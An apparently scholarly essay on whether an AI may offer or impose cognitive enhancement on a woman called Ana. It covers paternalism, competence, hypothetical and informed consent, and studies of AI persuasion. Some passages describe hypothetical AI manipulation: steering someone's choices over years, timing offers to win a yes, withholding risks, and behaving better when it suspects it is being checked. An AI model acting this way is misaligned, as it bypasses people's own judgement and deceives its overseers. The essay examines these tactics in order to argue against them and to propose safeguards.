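Thaler and Sunstein's test for a good nudge is whether it makes people better off *as judged by themselves*. This works well for pensions, since a saver wants money for old age both at thirty and at seventy. It doesn't work for Ana, because the course may change the standards by which she judges. She could expect it to make her worse off and later judge that it had made her better off, and the test doesn't specify which judgement counts.

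Koralus is most worried about scale. A canteen that puts the fruit at eye level affects one decision a day, while an AI assistant might be involved in most of the decisions a person makes. It could also word things differently for each person, so people couldn't compare notes and complain together. And since we partly find out what we value by making decisions, an assistant that steers many of them will influence the standards we use for later ones, including whether to keep using it. Ana's AI could spend five years recommending slightly harder books and slightly cleverer dinner guests, until one day she asked for the course herself. Each recommendation might have been good, but if the AI chose them all to bring about her request, she hasn't made up her own mind in the way the request suggests.

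### Wikler's argument

Everything so far has taken it for granted that Ana is competent. The philosopher Daniel Wikler, in a 2009 chapter in a book that Bostrom and Savulescu edited, asked whether people like her would still count as competent if others became much cleverer. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. We may sometimes override the decisions of adults with serious cognitive impairments for their own good, for example by managing their money.
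2. What entitles us to do this is that our mental abilities are so much greater than theirs.
3. Enhancement could make some people's abilities greater than ours by just as much.
4. So the enhanced would be entitled to override our decisions for our own good.

According to Bostrom and Savulescu, Wikler tentatively concludes that, in some circumstances at least, cognitively enhanced people might even have a *duty* to treat the rest of us paternalistically. Whether they should also have more political power is a separate question.

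The obvious objection is to the second premise, which makes someone's competence depend on how she compares with others. The usual view is that competence is a threshold set by the task. Ana doesn't stop being competent when her neighbours become cleverer, just as someone who can reach the top shelf doesn't lose that ability when a taller person walks in.

The relative view implies that every surgeon, judge and Nobel laureate would become incompetent to run their own lives on the day someone switched on an AI that outclassed everyone, though none of them had got worse at anything. A better AI the following year would make the first one incompetent too. Most people would reject the relative view rather than accept this.

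*Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes people in San Francisco who hope that humanity will hand over its future to a benevolent AI. As Teslo understands him, the writer Scott Alexander would rather let a godlike AI arrange the world as it sees fit, once people had satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned. Teslo doesn't see how most people would have consented to this. If everybody had agreed to the handover, it would at least be a real delegation, like Theodore's when he entrusts his savings to an adviser. But Alexander can't agree to it on Ana's behalf, and the AI's superior ability doesn't remove the need for her agreement.

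### When the tasks get harder

Wikler saw a weakness in the threshold view. If the task sets the threshold, a harder task sets a higher one. In his example, someone with a mild intellectual disability might manage well on a farm but struggle with the leases and credit agreements of a city, which people of average ability built to suit themselves. Enhanced people could likewise arrange society to suit themselves. If mortgages became so complicated that only an enhanced person could understand one, the rest of us would no longer be competent to take one out, even though our minds would be just as good as before.

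This is a real problem, but it does little to justify the AI overriding Ana's decision. Competence varies by task. Den Hartogh gives the example of someone who is competent to decide about their diet but not to manage their estate. Ana might need help with a mortgage in 2060 and still be the right person to decide what happens to her brain. And if a task has become too hard, there are alternatives to overriding people. Many adults with intellectual disabilities now live independently in cities because someone helps them with the paperwork. An AI that can understand the mortgage can presumably also explain it, or design a simpler one.

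Part of the decision about enhancement itself is too hard for anyone who hasn't had it. Ana can't work out for herself how likely she is to leave the choir, but the AI can give her an estimate, as doctors do with survival rates. She then has to decide how much leaving would matter to her, and being worse at statistics doesn't make her less qualified to decide that.

Den Hartogh has a deeper objection to thresholds. Ability comes in degrees, and the scale itself doesn't determine where to draw the line. To draw it, we need to know why we let people decide for themselves. One natural answer is that we should let a person decide once we have more reason to trust her judgement about her interests than our own. If an AI applied this test, nobody would qualify, because it could always trust its own judgement more. The threshold view would then imply Wikler's conclusion.

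But den Hartogh doesn't think that answer is complete. Making our own decisions is also part of our self-respect and our standing as equals, and it has value even when we decide badly. So instead of a fixed threshold, he proposes weighing how able the person is, how much harm she risks, how central the decision is to her own values, and how invasive it would be to overrule her. A law requiring moped riders to wear helmets does well on this test because it prevents serious injuries and riding without a helmet is central to few people's values.

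Den Hartogh also rejects an absolute ban on hard paternalism, so his view is about as unfavourable to Ana as a sensible view of competence can be. Even so, it clearly supports respecting her refusal. She reasons as well as most people, and refusing leaves her in good health. The decision concerns what she will care about for the rest of her life, so it could hardly be more central to her values. To overrule her, the AI would have to alter her brain against her will.

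Someone much less capable than Ana would still have a claim to respect. Bromwich and Millum (2026), in *The Separate Grounds of Competence*, argue that we should respect the decisions of people whose autonomy is only marginal, and that we can do this while still protecting them from harm. So even if we all came to look marginal beside the AI, that alone wouldn't entitle it to ignore what we say.

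The AI might also argue that Ana may be competent to refuse the course but not to accept it, since accepting is riskier and many doctors and ethicists think that riskier decisions require more competence. The philosopher Mark Wicclair objects, and Den Hartogh agrees, that competence can't be split up like this, because it is competence to *choose between* the two options. On this view, if Ana can't validly say yes, she can't validly say no either, and somebody else would have to decide for her.

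An AI could exploit this by declaring the decision too difficult for any unenhanced person and then making it for all of them. But when a patient with pneumonia can't decide about treatment, we appoint someone to decide for him because a decision has to be made and doing nothing is also dangerous. Ana doesn't need the course. If nobody is in a position to authorise an optional change to a healthy person's mind, nobody should make it.

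### What she would have agreed to

The AI might still say that Ana consents in a way, because she *would* agree if she knew what it knows. This is *hypothetical consent*, meaning what a person would agree to if she were better informed or wiser.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, gave an influential account of such idealised wishes in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). In his opening example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. If we hand him box A, we do what he asked but give him an empty box. Yudkowsky says that Fred's *decision* was for box A and his *volition* was for box B. We find his volition by working out what he would choose if we corrected his mistake.

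Yudkowsky then makes the corrections much larger. He imagines a powerful AI working out what people would want if they had more knowledge and quicker minds, had become more like the people they hope to be, and had developed further in one another's company. These *extrapolated* wishes will sometimes conflict, so the AI should act on them only where they agree, which is the *coherent* part. He also wanted blocking an action to require less agreement than approving one. He proposed this as a goal for the first very powerful AI, acting for humanity as a whole, and not as a way to get around an individual's refusal.

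But it might seem to authorise Ana's course, because two of the corrections, more knowledge and a quicker mind, are roughly what the course would give her. To find out what extrapolated Ana wants, the AI would in effect simulate an enhanced Ana and ask whether she is glad, and it already expects that she would be.

The simulated Ana's approval is weak evidence that the AI should put the present Ana through the change, because people often come to endorse what has shaped them. A simulation of Ana after ten years in a convent may well approve of convents, and a simulation of her after ten years in the army may approve of the army.

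In 1995, Connie Rosati raised a related problem for the theory that what is good for a person is what she would want if she were fully informed. To be fully informed about the lives open to her, Ana would have to know what it's like to live them, and living them would change her. Someone who has lived as a nun may no longer be able to appreciate a soldier's life, and vice versa. What the fully informed Ana wants would then depend on which lives she had sampled and in what order. She may also have become so different that the real Ana has no reason to accept her judgment.

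In *On the Limits of Idealized Values* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that this problem is general. There are many reasonable ways to idealise someone, they may give different answers, and often there will be no fact about which is right. At some point a person has to decide which of her possible selves to listen to, and if the AI picks the method that yields a yes, it makes that decision for her.

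Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has defended idealisation against some of these worries while considering how an AI might learn people's values. One objection is that an idealised person, reflecting in safe and comfortable surroundings, would lack the experience needed to judge real situations. For example, the journalist Christopher Hitchens knew the facts about waterboarding but doubted that it was torture until he voluntarily underwent it in 2008. Christiano replies that the idealised person can take as long as she likes and have any experience she thinks would improve her judgement, not just those the designer gives her.

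This is a good reply to that objection. A version of Ana who could sample different lives at her own pace, stop when she felt she was losing herself and discuss it all with her friends would be a far better guide than a version who had only been through the course. But Christiano's process still needs a starting point, and two sensible ones could produce different results. The reflecting Ana might also decline some experiences because they are awful, as most people would decline waterboarding, and then she wouldn't know what they are like.

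Even if every method gave the answer yes, the AI would still not have Ana's permission. Ronald Dworkin made this point in 1973 about the hypothetical contract in John Rawls's theory of justice. Suppose that on Monday I don't know what my painting is worth, and would have sold it to you for $100. On Tuesday I find out that it is valuable. You can't take the painting on Wednesday and leave me $100 on the grounds that I would have agreed on Monday, because a contract I would have signed doesn't bind me if I never signed it.

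Even if I would be happy to sell the painting once I understood the art market, you still have to buy it from me. You can explain the art market to me, just as we can tell Fred where the diamond is and let him ask for box B. So the objection holds even though I was ignorant on Monday and extrapolated Ana is supposed to be well informed.

Hypothetical consent does seem to count in hospitals. Doctors operate on an unconscious man after a car crash because he would surely want them to. They rely on a guess about what he would say because they can't ask him, and he will die if they wait. If he wakes up and refuses, his refusal overrides their guess. Ana is awake, so her actual answer likewise overrides any guess about what she would say.

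So extrapolation can help the AI decide what to offer, but it isn't permission to act. If Ana would regret part of the course under almost any way of idealising her, the AI should probably leave that part out, or at least warn her. If she would welcome something modest under almost all of them, such as a better memory for names, the AI could suggest that first. If the methods disagree, she would probably like to know. Hearing that some versions of her are delighted with the change and others miss the choir terribly would help her decide.

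### Whether an offer can do harm

Yudkowsky thinks that giving people another option can harm them, even if they can always refuse it. In *31 Laws of Fun* (2009), his advice on imagining a good future, he points out that losses hurt more than equal gains please, so people with several attractive options tend to dwell on the ones they gave up. People also predictably make certain kinds of mistakes. And an easy way around a challenge makes the challenge feel less real, even to those who refuse to take it.

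Ana has been struggling to help her daughter with physics homework. This used to be because physics is hard, but since the AI offered her the course and she turned it down, it has been a result of her own choice. She can refuse the offer, but she can't undo having received it. Nobody seems to have studied how people react to offers like this one, so it's difficult to say how much it would bother her, and some people would forget about it in a week.

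The extreme case is what Yudkowsky calls a devil's offer, such as a drug so pleasant and addictive that one weak moment would ruin a person's life. He suggests that more dangerous options should have locks that are harder to open, so that anyone who can get at them is also likely to understand them. But he doesn't want people to be so well protected that they can never harm themselves. A tablet left on Ana's bedside table that would permanently double her intelligence might be a devil's offer, but a staged course that she can think about for as long as she likes isn't.

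In *Free to Optimize* (2009), Yudkowsky describes a less obvious way that help can take something away from a person. For example, an AI wants you to earn at least $1,000,000. It predicts that you'll earn $999,750 without help, so it gives you $250 and leaves. You then earn the rest. How much of the $1,000,000 was your own doing?

On one view, you were responsible for nearly all of the million, since the AI contributed only 0.025% of it. On the other view, you were responsible for none of it, because the AI would have predicted your doing nothing and given you the full million, so you would have ended up with the same amount whatever you did. Yudkowsky finds something right in the second view. It implies that an AI that gave you a flat $1,000,000 and left you to earn another $999,750 would help you far more but control you less, because every dollar you earned would change how much you had.

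Offers of enhancement can work like the $250. Suppose the AI can predict Ana's answers well, and makes the offer only on a day and in words that will get a yes. She says yes freely, for her own reasons. But the AI would have waited for a better day if it had predicted a refusal, so she was never likely to refuse. Her choice no longer determines what happens to her in the way it seems to.

Yudkowsky's solution is to improve the rules people live under and then let them run their own lives. He compares this with the law, where judges follow precedent partly so that people can predict the consequences of their actions. People can build aeroplanes by learning how gravity works, without needing an exception to it. An AI could similarly offer enhancement under a fixed public rule, giving everyone the same description and the same way to request it. That would also deal with Koralus's worry about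 personalised nudges, since Ana and her friends could compare the offers they received.

An AI that tells everyone the same thing, however, can't warn Ana about her choir. The best arrangement is probably a fixed rule about when and how it offers the course, with personal advice for those who ask. Yudkowsky also advises trying to change people's surroundings before altering their minds. If Ana mainly wants to understand her daughter's homework, a good physics tutor might be all the help she needs.

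### Whether withholding the offer is paternalist

If offering an enhancement can do harm, perhaps the AI should not mention it. Whether that would be paternalist depends on what Ana has asked and why the AI keeps quiet.

If she understands the course and asks for it, and the AI refuses because it thinks she would be happier as she is, the refusal is hard paternalism. The AI is overruling her informed choice for her own good, just as it would be if it enhanced her by force. Refusing is less bad than forcing her, since it doesn't alter her mind. If the AI refused for another reason, such as a danger to her neighbours, it wouldn't be acting paternalistically.

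*Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* proposes that AI systems, increasingly in place of people, judge whether an interaction would preserve a person's long-term control over her life, and that preserving this control be a separate goal from giving her what she wants. This would guard against an assistant that gradually takes over someone's decisions. But it could also lead an AI to refuse Ana the course, overriding her decision in order to protect her ability to decide. The AI would do better to tell her about the danger and let her weigh it.

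If Ana has never asked what is available, the AI may keep quiet without wronging her. A doctor doesn't have to describe cosmetic operations to a patient who comes in with a cough. But the AI would wrong her if it lied when she asked, or hid the course so that she could never find out about it. It could publish what it offers and let people tell it not to bring the subject up, much as gamblers can ask casinos to turn them away. Ana could then decide for herself whether to hear about the course, although she would have to know that such courses existed.

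### What developers tell their models

AI companies have started to write down how their models should treat people's choices, but this guidance was written for conversations and office work rather than brain enhancement. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models (January 2026) asks Claude to respect a user's right to make decisions within her own life. If she wants help with something legal that endangers only herself, Claude should weigh her welfare against her autonomy and generally err on the side of autonomy. This is close to Mill's position, although "generally" allows exceptions that Mill would have rejected.

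Anthropic also wants Claude to care about users' long-term flourishing without being paternalistic, and not to influence people by exploiting their psychological weaknesses or bypassing their reason. It considers reliance on Claude acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who just wants a working program needn't learn to code, but someone who has said she wants to improve may not endorse having Claude write it for her. This hypothetical test limits what Claude may encourage but doesn't let Claude do something to a person who has refused, so it fits the modest role that hypothetical consent can play.

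Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct (September 2026) deals mainly with people's control over AI. As *THE Journal* reported, it ranks human control above a model's capability and autonomy and above finishing a task. Models have to accept being shut down, and have to fail at a task if they could complete it only by getting round the rules. These rules help if the AI turns out to be badly mistaken, but they don't by themselves protect Ana's control over her own decisions. An AI could shut down whenever its operator told it to and still, on the operator's instructions, sign her up for a course that starts on Monday unless she cancels.

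## Informed consent when the adviser can persuade almost anyone

If the AI may neither override Ana nor enrol her by default, it needs her *informed consent*, which a competent person gives by voluntarily authorising an intervention with adequate understanding. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, this requirement came to dominate medicine during the twentieth century, replacing an older ethos of trusting the doctor's judgement. Requiring consent works tolerably well with doctors, who know more than their patients but usually aren't much more persuasive than other people. Ana's AI might be so persuasive that she would agree to almost anything it proposed.

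### What consent requires

*A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (Faden and Beauchamp, 1986) discusses five elements of consent: competence, disclosure, understanding, voluntariness and authorisation. Ana is competent, and having a cleverer adviser doesn't change that. By authorisation, Faden and Beauchamp mean more than going along with something. A patient who holds out his arm because he assumes an injection is compulsory hasn't authorised it. Authorisation is also easy to secure, because the AI can tell Ana that the decision is hers and ask for an explicit yes.

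Disclosure means telling the person what she needs to know. The leading British case is the UK Supreme Court's *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery had diabetes, which tends to produce large babies, so she faced a 9–10% risk of a serious complication during birth. According to LAG's *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board*, a short summary of the case, her doctor didn't mention the risk because most women who heard about it chose a caesarean, which the doctor thought was not in their interests. The complication happened, and her son was born with severe disabilities.

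British courts used to let doctors withhold a risk if a responsible body of medical opinion supported doing so. The Supreme Court replaced this with a test based on the patient, which *Change in Doctors' Information Obligations* quotes in full. A doctor must disclose a risk if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably care about it, or if the doctor knows, or ought to know, that this particular patient would. The doctor must also mention reasonable alternatives.

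The AI can easily apply this test to Ana. Any reasonable person would want to know that the course may change her values. Most people wouldn't care how the course affects choir attendance, but Ana would, and an AI that has talked to her for ten years ought to know that. It also has to mention alternatives, such as a milder course or a physics tutor.

A well-meaning AI would be tempted to keep quiet for the same reason as the doctor. Suppose most people decline the course when they hear that they could lose a hobby they love, and the AI thinks most of them are making a mistake. She would still need to hear about the choir, even if leaving it out seemed kind, because she can't make an informed decision without information that would change her answer.

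The AI shouldn't tell Ana everything, either. The Supreme Court warned that doctors don't fulfil their duty by bombarding patients with technical information they can't be expected to grasp. An AI could write an entirely accurate report that mentions the choir only on page 300, where Ana would probably miss it.

Understanding is harder to achieve, since Ana can't follow the neuroscience. She doesn't have to. Bromwich and Millum (2013) argue that consent can be valid even if the person doesn't understand everything that she ought to have been told. Their opening case is a 1963 experiment at a Brooklyn hospital, in which researchers injected patients with live cancer cells without telling them that the cells were cancerous. The researchers wronged those patients by hiding this, and would have done so even if the patients had known no biology. Ana likewise needs to know what the course will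 probably do to her life, and that she can refuse it, but she can leave the synapses to the AI. (Some of the outcomes may be impossible to picture in advance, which is a separate problem.)

A very persuasive AI puts the voluntariness of informed consent at risk. An aligned AI wouldn't threaten Ana, but it might persuade her so effectively that she has little real choice.

### Telling persuasion from manipulation

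Giving someone reasons doesn't normally make her choice less voluntary, but *manipulation* does, because it bypasses her judgement. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) similarly distinguishes persuasion, which offers people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which avoids that process by deceiving them.

A real conversation usually contains some of each. One test for separating them is whether the AI could tell Ana what it is doing without spoiling the effect. If it says, "I'm showing you the results for people like you because I think they should change your mind", the results are still worth reading. If it says, "I'm raising this tonight because you give in more easily when you're tired", the trick probably stops working.

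*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports an experiment that comes close to applying this test. In it, 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy. One group got no warning, another saw a prominent label saying the content was AI-generated, and a third saw both the label and the chatbot's instructions, including one to hide its goal. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 in the first group and 13.1 in the second, but only 6.3 in the third. The label made no difference, probably because nearly everyone already knew they were talking to an AI.

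Manipulation may account for less than half of the chatbot's influence, because people who learn that someone wants to persuade them may also start discounting good arguments.

The philosopher Robert Noggle suggests another test, which is whether the influencer is trying to make someone believe, want or feel something the influencer considers mistaken. Suppose the AI knows that three of Ana's colleagues have taken the course and forty others have turned it down, but mentions only the three so that she will feel left behind. Everything it says is true, but it is trying to give her a false picture.

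The AI could pass both tests by openly telling Ana that it means to convince her and believing every word it says, yet still produce arguments faster than she can think about them. So we also need to ask whether its method would have worked just as well if the course had been bad for her.

### When a yes proves nothing

In the forum post *Hacking humans*, Stuart Armstrong (2017) discusses AI persuasion in general and points out that we judge methods of persuasion partly by how well they work. We accept a quiet twenty-minute chat, but we call it brainwashing to keep someone awake for twenty days while repeating the same message. An AI might achieve the effects of brainwashing with only a chat. Armstrong concludes that if an AI can convince anyone of anything under certain conditions, then persuasion under those conditions probably doesn't depend on what is true.

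The same reasoning applies to consent, and a calculation shows how much difference it makes. Suppose that before anyone asks Ana, there is a 70% chance that the course would be good for her. Suppose also that people like her accept 90% of the time if it would be good for them and 30% of the time if it would be bad. Out of 1,000 such people, it would be good for 700, of whom 630 accept, and bad for 300, of whom 90 accept. That makes 720 acceptances, of which 630 are good decisions. So by Bayes' rule, which says how to update a probability on new evidence, Ana's yes raises the probability to 87.5%:

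P(good | yes) = (0.9 × 0.7) / (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3) = 0.875

Now suppose that the adviser can persuade almost anyone, and that people accept 99% of the time if the course would be good for them and 97% of the time if it would be bad. Out of 1,000 people, 693 accept a course that would be good for them and 291 accept one that would be bad. Ana's acceptance therefore raises the probability that the course would be good for her from 70% to only 70.4%. The size of that increase depends on the ratio between the two acceptance rates, which has fallen from 3 to about 1.02.

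A refusal would still be evidence that the course is bad for the person. Only 16 of the 1,000 people refuse this adviser, and the course would have been bad for 9 of them, so a refusal lowers the probability that the course would be good for the person to about 44%. An AI that trusted its own powers of persuasion should give more weight to a rare refusal than to the hundreds of acceptances.

The point of asking Ana was to get a second opinion from someone who knows her life from the inside. If the AI talks her into a yes, she is only repeating its opinion, like a pupil repeating an answer the teacher gave. An aligned AI tries to persuade people only when it thinks the course would be good for them, so her yes does go together with a good outcome, but the 70% already includes the AI's opinion.

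Some evidence suggests that present-day AI can persuade people of false things about as well as true ones. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued either for or against it. Across several models, they found no consistent advantage for the truth. But the AI became much worse at promoting conspiracies when they told it to use only accurate information. An honest adviser should therefore do better than the second calculation suggests, though honesty may help less with Ana's question, which depends partly on what she cares about.

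### Whether the AI has to use its powers

One commenter on Armstrong's post doubted that being a computer would give an AI any special charisma, but experiments have since made that doubt harder to maintain. A better reply is that an AI that could talk Ana into anything doesn't have to do so. A heavyweight boxer could settle every argument with his fists, but his friends don't conclude that they only agree with him out of fear.

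The acceptance rates in the calculation apply to the conversation Ana actually has. If the AI describes the course plainly and then leaves her alone, the rates might be close to 90% and 30%, even if it could have been more persuasive.

This reply is correct but incomplete, because Ana can't easily tell whether the AI is holding back. And if the AI can predict how she will react to each way of describing the course, it can't choose one without knowingly influencing her reaction. That is another reason for it to give everyone the same description, adding only the facts that Ana in particular would care about.

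### Evidence and permission

The calculation treats consent as evidence about what is good for Ana, but consent also gives permission. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* describes it as a way for competent adults to permit acts that would otherwise violate their rights. *Can AI be Consentful?* (Pistilli and Trevelin, 2025) calls this consent's role as a gateway, since it gives others access to something normally protected.

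Hypothetical consent can be good evidence that something would benefit a person without giving anyone permission to do it. Actual consent can also give permission when it is no evidence of benefit. Suppose Ana lends her car to her brother, a terrible driver, and fully expects to regret it. Her yes gives him permission to take the car, even though it is no evidence that lending it was good for her.

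Someone's agreement to a proposal may give permission even when it is little evidence that the proposal is good for them. Most patients accept whatever operation their surgeon recommends, and since they can't tell a good recommendation from a bad one, they could well accept 99% of the good ones and 97% of the bad ones. Yet we don't usually think that these surgeons are operating without consent.

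A patient who trusts her surgeon can still refuse treatment. A Jehovah's Witness who won't accept blood transfusions will refuse one however highly she thinks of the surgeon, so her answer depends on what she cares about, even if it doesn't depend on whether the surgeon is right. But suppose an AI could persuade a patient to accept cognitive enhancement whatever she cared about, using one argument if she loved singing in a choir and another if she feared surgery. Her answer would then depend on the choice the AI was aiming for and hardly at all on her own wishes. Her consent would be worth very little, because she couldn't have withheld it.

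Even if the AI is right that the course is good for Ana, it therefore has to conduct the conversation so that she would have refused had she been somewhat different. It also has to accept that she may refuse as she is.

### How persuasive AI is now

The largest comparison of AI with skilled human persuaders is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human trying to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated.

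The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who voted on which policies to argue for, prepared in advance and could win up to £1,000. They moved people 8.3 points compared with the control group, and the AI moved people 4.6 points more. Eight hours of coaching, with the chance to practise against the same AI, narrowed the debaters' gap but did not close it.

The AI seems to have won simply by writing more. It wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was better than the number of *accurate* claims did. Whether people thought their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to whether it had.

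In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. An AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence compared with the control group, while professional fundraisers raised it by 6.6 pence.

These results are impressive, but they are far below a 97% acceptance rate. Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with between 24% and 34% after talking to the various groups of humans. An adviser that can win over nearly half of the people who disagree with it in 15 minutes is formidable, but Ana would still have a fair chance of saying no.

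Covert persuasion looks much weaker so far. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up, an ordinary chatbot, or an ordinary chatbot followed by a single openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted views by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. The open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, or about 21 points.

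This result slightly eases the fear that an assistant could spend years steering Ana towards the course without her noticing. But economic policy may not come up often in people's chats, whereas almost anything Ana discusses with her AI could bear on how she would like her mind to work. The result also suggests that the conversation in which the AI openly makes its case needs the most protection.

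Outside experiments, AI has shown little sign of persuading people on a large scale. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) looked for such persuasion and concluded that the results from studies haven't carried over to the real world. This may be partly because people can end the conversation. Ana can too, but she has more reason than most to keep listening, because her AI is usually right. None of these experiments offered participants a change to their own minds, which people would presumably guard more carefully than their views on housing policy.

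### Safeguards

The simplest safeguard is for the AI not to argue for the course. It could only describe what would happen and answer Ana's questions. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports an experiment with 572 participants, in which some acted as advisers and the rest decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to charity. Talking with an AI or a human adviser beforehand didn't change how much people gave. Hackenburg and colleagues' AI did raise donations, perhaps partly because they had told it to, though the sums of money also differed.

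However, an AI can steer someone without arguing, by choosing which facts to give and in what order. Ana will also probably ask what it thinks. *Informed Consent: Meaning and Elements* includes a recommendation among the elements of consent, in a list taken from Beauchamp and the philosopher James Childress, and most patients would be annoyed by a doctor who refused to make one. If Ana asks, the AI could give its opinion once, in a reply about as long and as slow as a person's. That would remove much of the advantage that Hackenburg and colleagues found.

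The AI should also encourage Ana to argue back. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which everyone talked to an AI, but half thought it was a human. People who knew it was an AI argued less and were more easily persuaded, apparently because they saw no point in trying to change its mind. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, however, cite an earlier study in which it made little difference whether people thought they were talking to an AI or a human. If Ana's AI can change its recommendation in response to a good point, it should tell her so.

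An independent second adviser could catch whatever the first one left out. This works at least for false claims, since Costello and colleagues found that later corrections could reverse the effect of an AI that had promoted a conspiracy theory. But a second copy of the same AI would probably share its blind spots. A human adviser would be more independent but less persuasive than the AI, judging by the results for world-champion debaters. Ana's friends from the choir know her well, but they also want her to keep singing with them. Ana should at least choose the second adviser herself, and the first AI shouldn't be able to see their conversations or reply to them unless she asks.

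The AI could also argue both sides. Ana would then hear the best case against the course, which few of her friends could make. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a similar method for supervising AI systems, in which two AIs debate in front of a human judge. They hoped that lying would be harder than exposing a lie. But if a single AI makes both cases, Ana has to trust it not to make one of them slightly worse. Using separate AIs that each try to win would fix that, but the result might then depend on which side is easier to argue for. Giving both sides equal time also makes a question look evenly balanced when it isn't.

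Hackenburg and colleagues provide the best evidence for a waiting period. When they contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months. So if the AI made its case in January and then kept quiet, most of its effect on Ana might be gone by the autumn. Waiting a week would probably reduce the effect much less, since earlier studies found effects that lasted a month or two.

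But people who wait forget good arguments along with bad ones. Ana could write down her reasons in January and see whether they still convince her in October. The delay is useless if the AI keeps pressuring her by bringing the subject up. Waiting would be a bad idea for someone with appendicitis, but it does a healthy woman of 45 fairly little harm.

Doctors often test patients' understanding by asking them to explain a procedure in their own words. A similar test would show whether Ana wrongly believes that her love of the choir is safe. It wouldn't show whether the AI had manipulated her, because people who have been talked into something can usually explain it well. If the AI wrote the test, the test might only check that she could repeat what she had been told, so somebody else should write it and check the facts. Ana should have to pass before she can accept the enhancement, but not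 before she can refuse it. Otherwise, the AI could keep her studying until she agreed.

The test could include questions about the AI's influence on her, but knowing about an influence doesn't always stop it. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues, 2025) argues that social robots trigger social instincts by smiling and holding people's gaze, and that some users may be unable to resist even when they know how the robot works. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) found that a warning gave partial protection. In two experiments with 3,208 people, a short warning that AI can be set up to persuade and may present information selectively cut the AI's effect on political views by about 48%.

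All of these safeguards need "no" as the default, so that Ana doesn't take the course if she fails the test, loses interest during the wait or can't decide between two advisers. The default protects her whenever the process visibly breaks down, but not if the AI has quietly talked her into a confident yes. It also means that some people who would have loved the course will never take it because they didn't get round to answering.

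Researchers could check whether the safeguards work together by measuring the two acceptance rates. They would recruit volunteers who agree in advance that some of the offers they receive over the next year will be fake. A devoted musician might get an accurately described offer to become much faster at arithmetic but indifferent to music. The AI would present it by the same procedure as a real offer, but nobody would receive the enhancement. If volunteers accepted the fakes nearly as often as the offers that suited them, the procedure would be producing worthless consent, because people would be agreeing largely regardless of whether an offer suited them. Researchers would have to prevent the AI from working out which offers were real, since it might behave better when it knew that someone was checking. The trial could also test only changes that people can already recognise as bad for someone,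 and Ana's course is difficult partly because nobody is sure whether it is one of them.

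## Consenting to a change in what one values

Suppose Ana has heard the best case against the course, waited until October and passed a test showing she understands the facts. She knows she will probably stop caring about the choir. But because she loves to sing, she can only imagine leaving it as a loss, and the enhanced Ana might not feel one. Can she consent to becoming a person whose point of view she can't take up?

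### Paul's vampires

The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience *transformative* if it teaches a person something she could learn only by having it and changes her core preferences. Her best-known example, which she retells in *Vampires and life decisions* (Oxford University Press, 2014), is a one-time chance to become a vampire. The bite is painless and the change is permanent. You would be strong, fast and elegant, with intense new senses, but you would have to drink the blood of humanely farmed animals and sleep in a coffin. All your friends have become vampires. They love it and would never go back, but they say they can't explain it to a human.

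A review of Paul's book *Transformative Experience* calls her reasoning "the argument from radical ignorance". It goes roughly like this:

1. To choose rationally between two lives by what they would be like, a person has to know how good each would be to live.
2. She can't know how good a life would be to live without knowing what it is like.
3. She can't know what being a vampire is like until she is one.
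4. So she can't rationally choose to become a vampire on this basis, and she can't rationally refuse on it either.

More disclosure doesn't help, because nobody could put the missing knowledge into words. Paul borrows a case from the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary has spent her life in a black-and-white room and has read everything about colour. When she goes outside and sees a red fire engine, she still learns what red looks like. Ana's AI could likewise describe her enhanced brain perfectly and forecast exactly how she would spend her weekends, without telling her what it would be like to be that person.

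Asking people who have already changed has a weakness, which Paul points out in *Becoming a Vampire* (2014). Friends who have become vampires now have vampires' preferences, so their enthusiasm is mostly evidence that being a vampire suits vampires. Even if you could picture the new life perfectly, the human and the vampire may judge the choice differently, and it isn't clear whose judgement should decide.

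The second step of the argument is open to doubt. People know that being eaten by a shark is worth avoiding without having experienced it. One reply, which Pettigrew (2018) discusses in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, is to treat uncertainty about how much you will like something like any other uncertainty. Ana could put a 70% chance on loving her new life and a 30% chance on disliking it, perhaps using data on other people. Paul accepts that a person could decide this way but finds it unsatisfying, because the decision would then rest on how people in general respond and not on Ana's own view of her future. According to *Who are you?*, an article in *Synthese*, the crux of Paul's problem is that a person can't make the choice both rationally and authentically.

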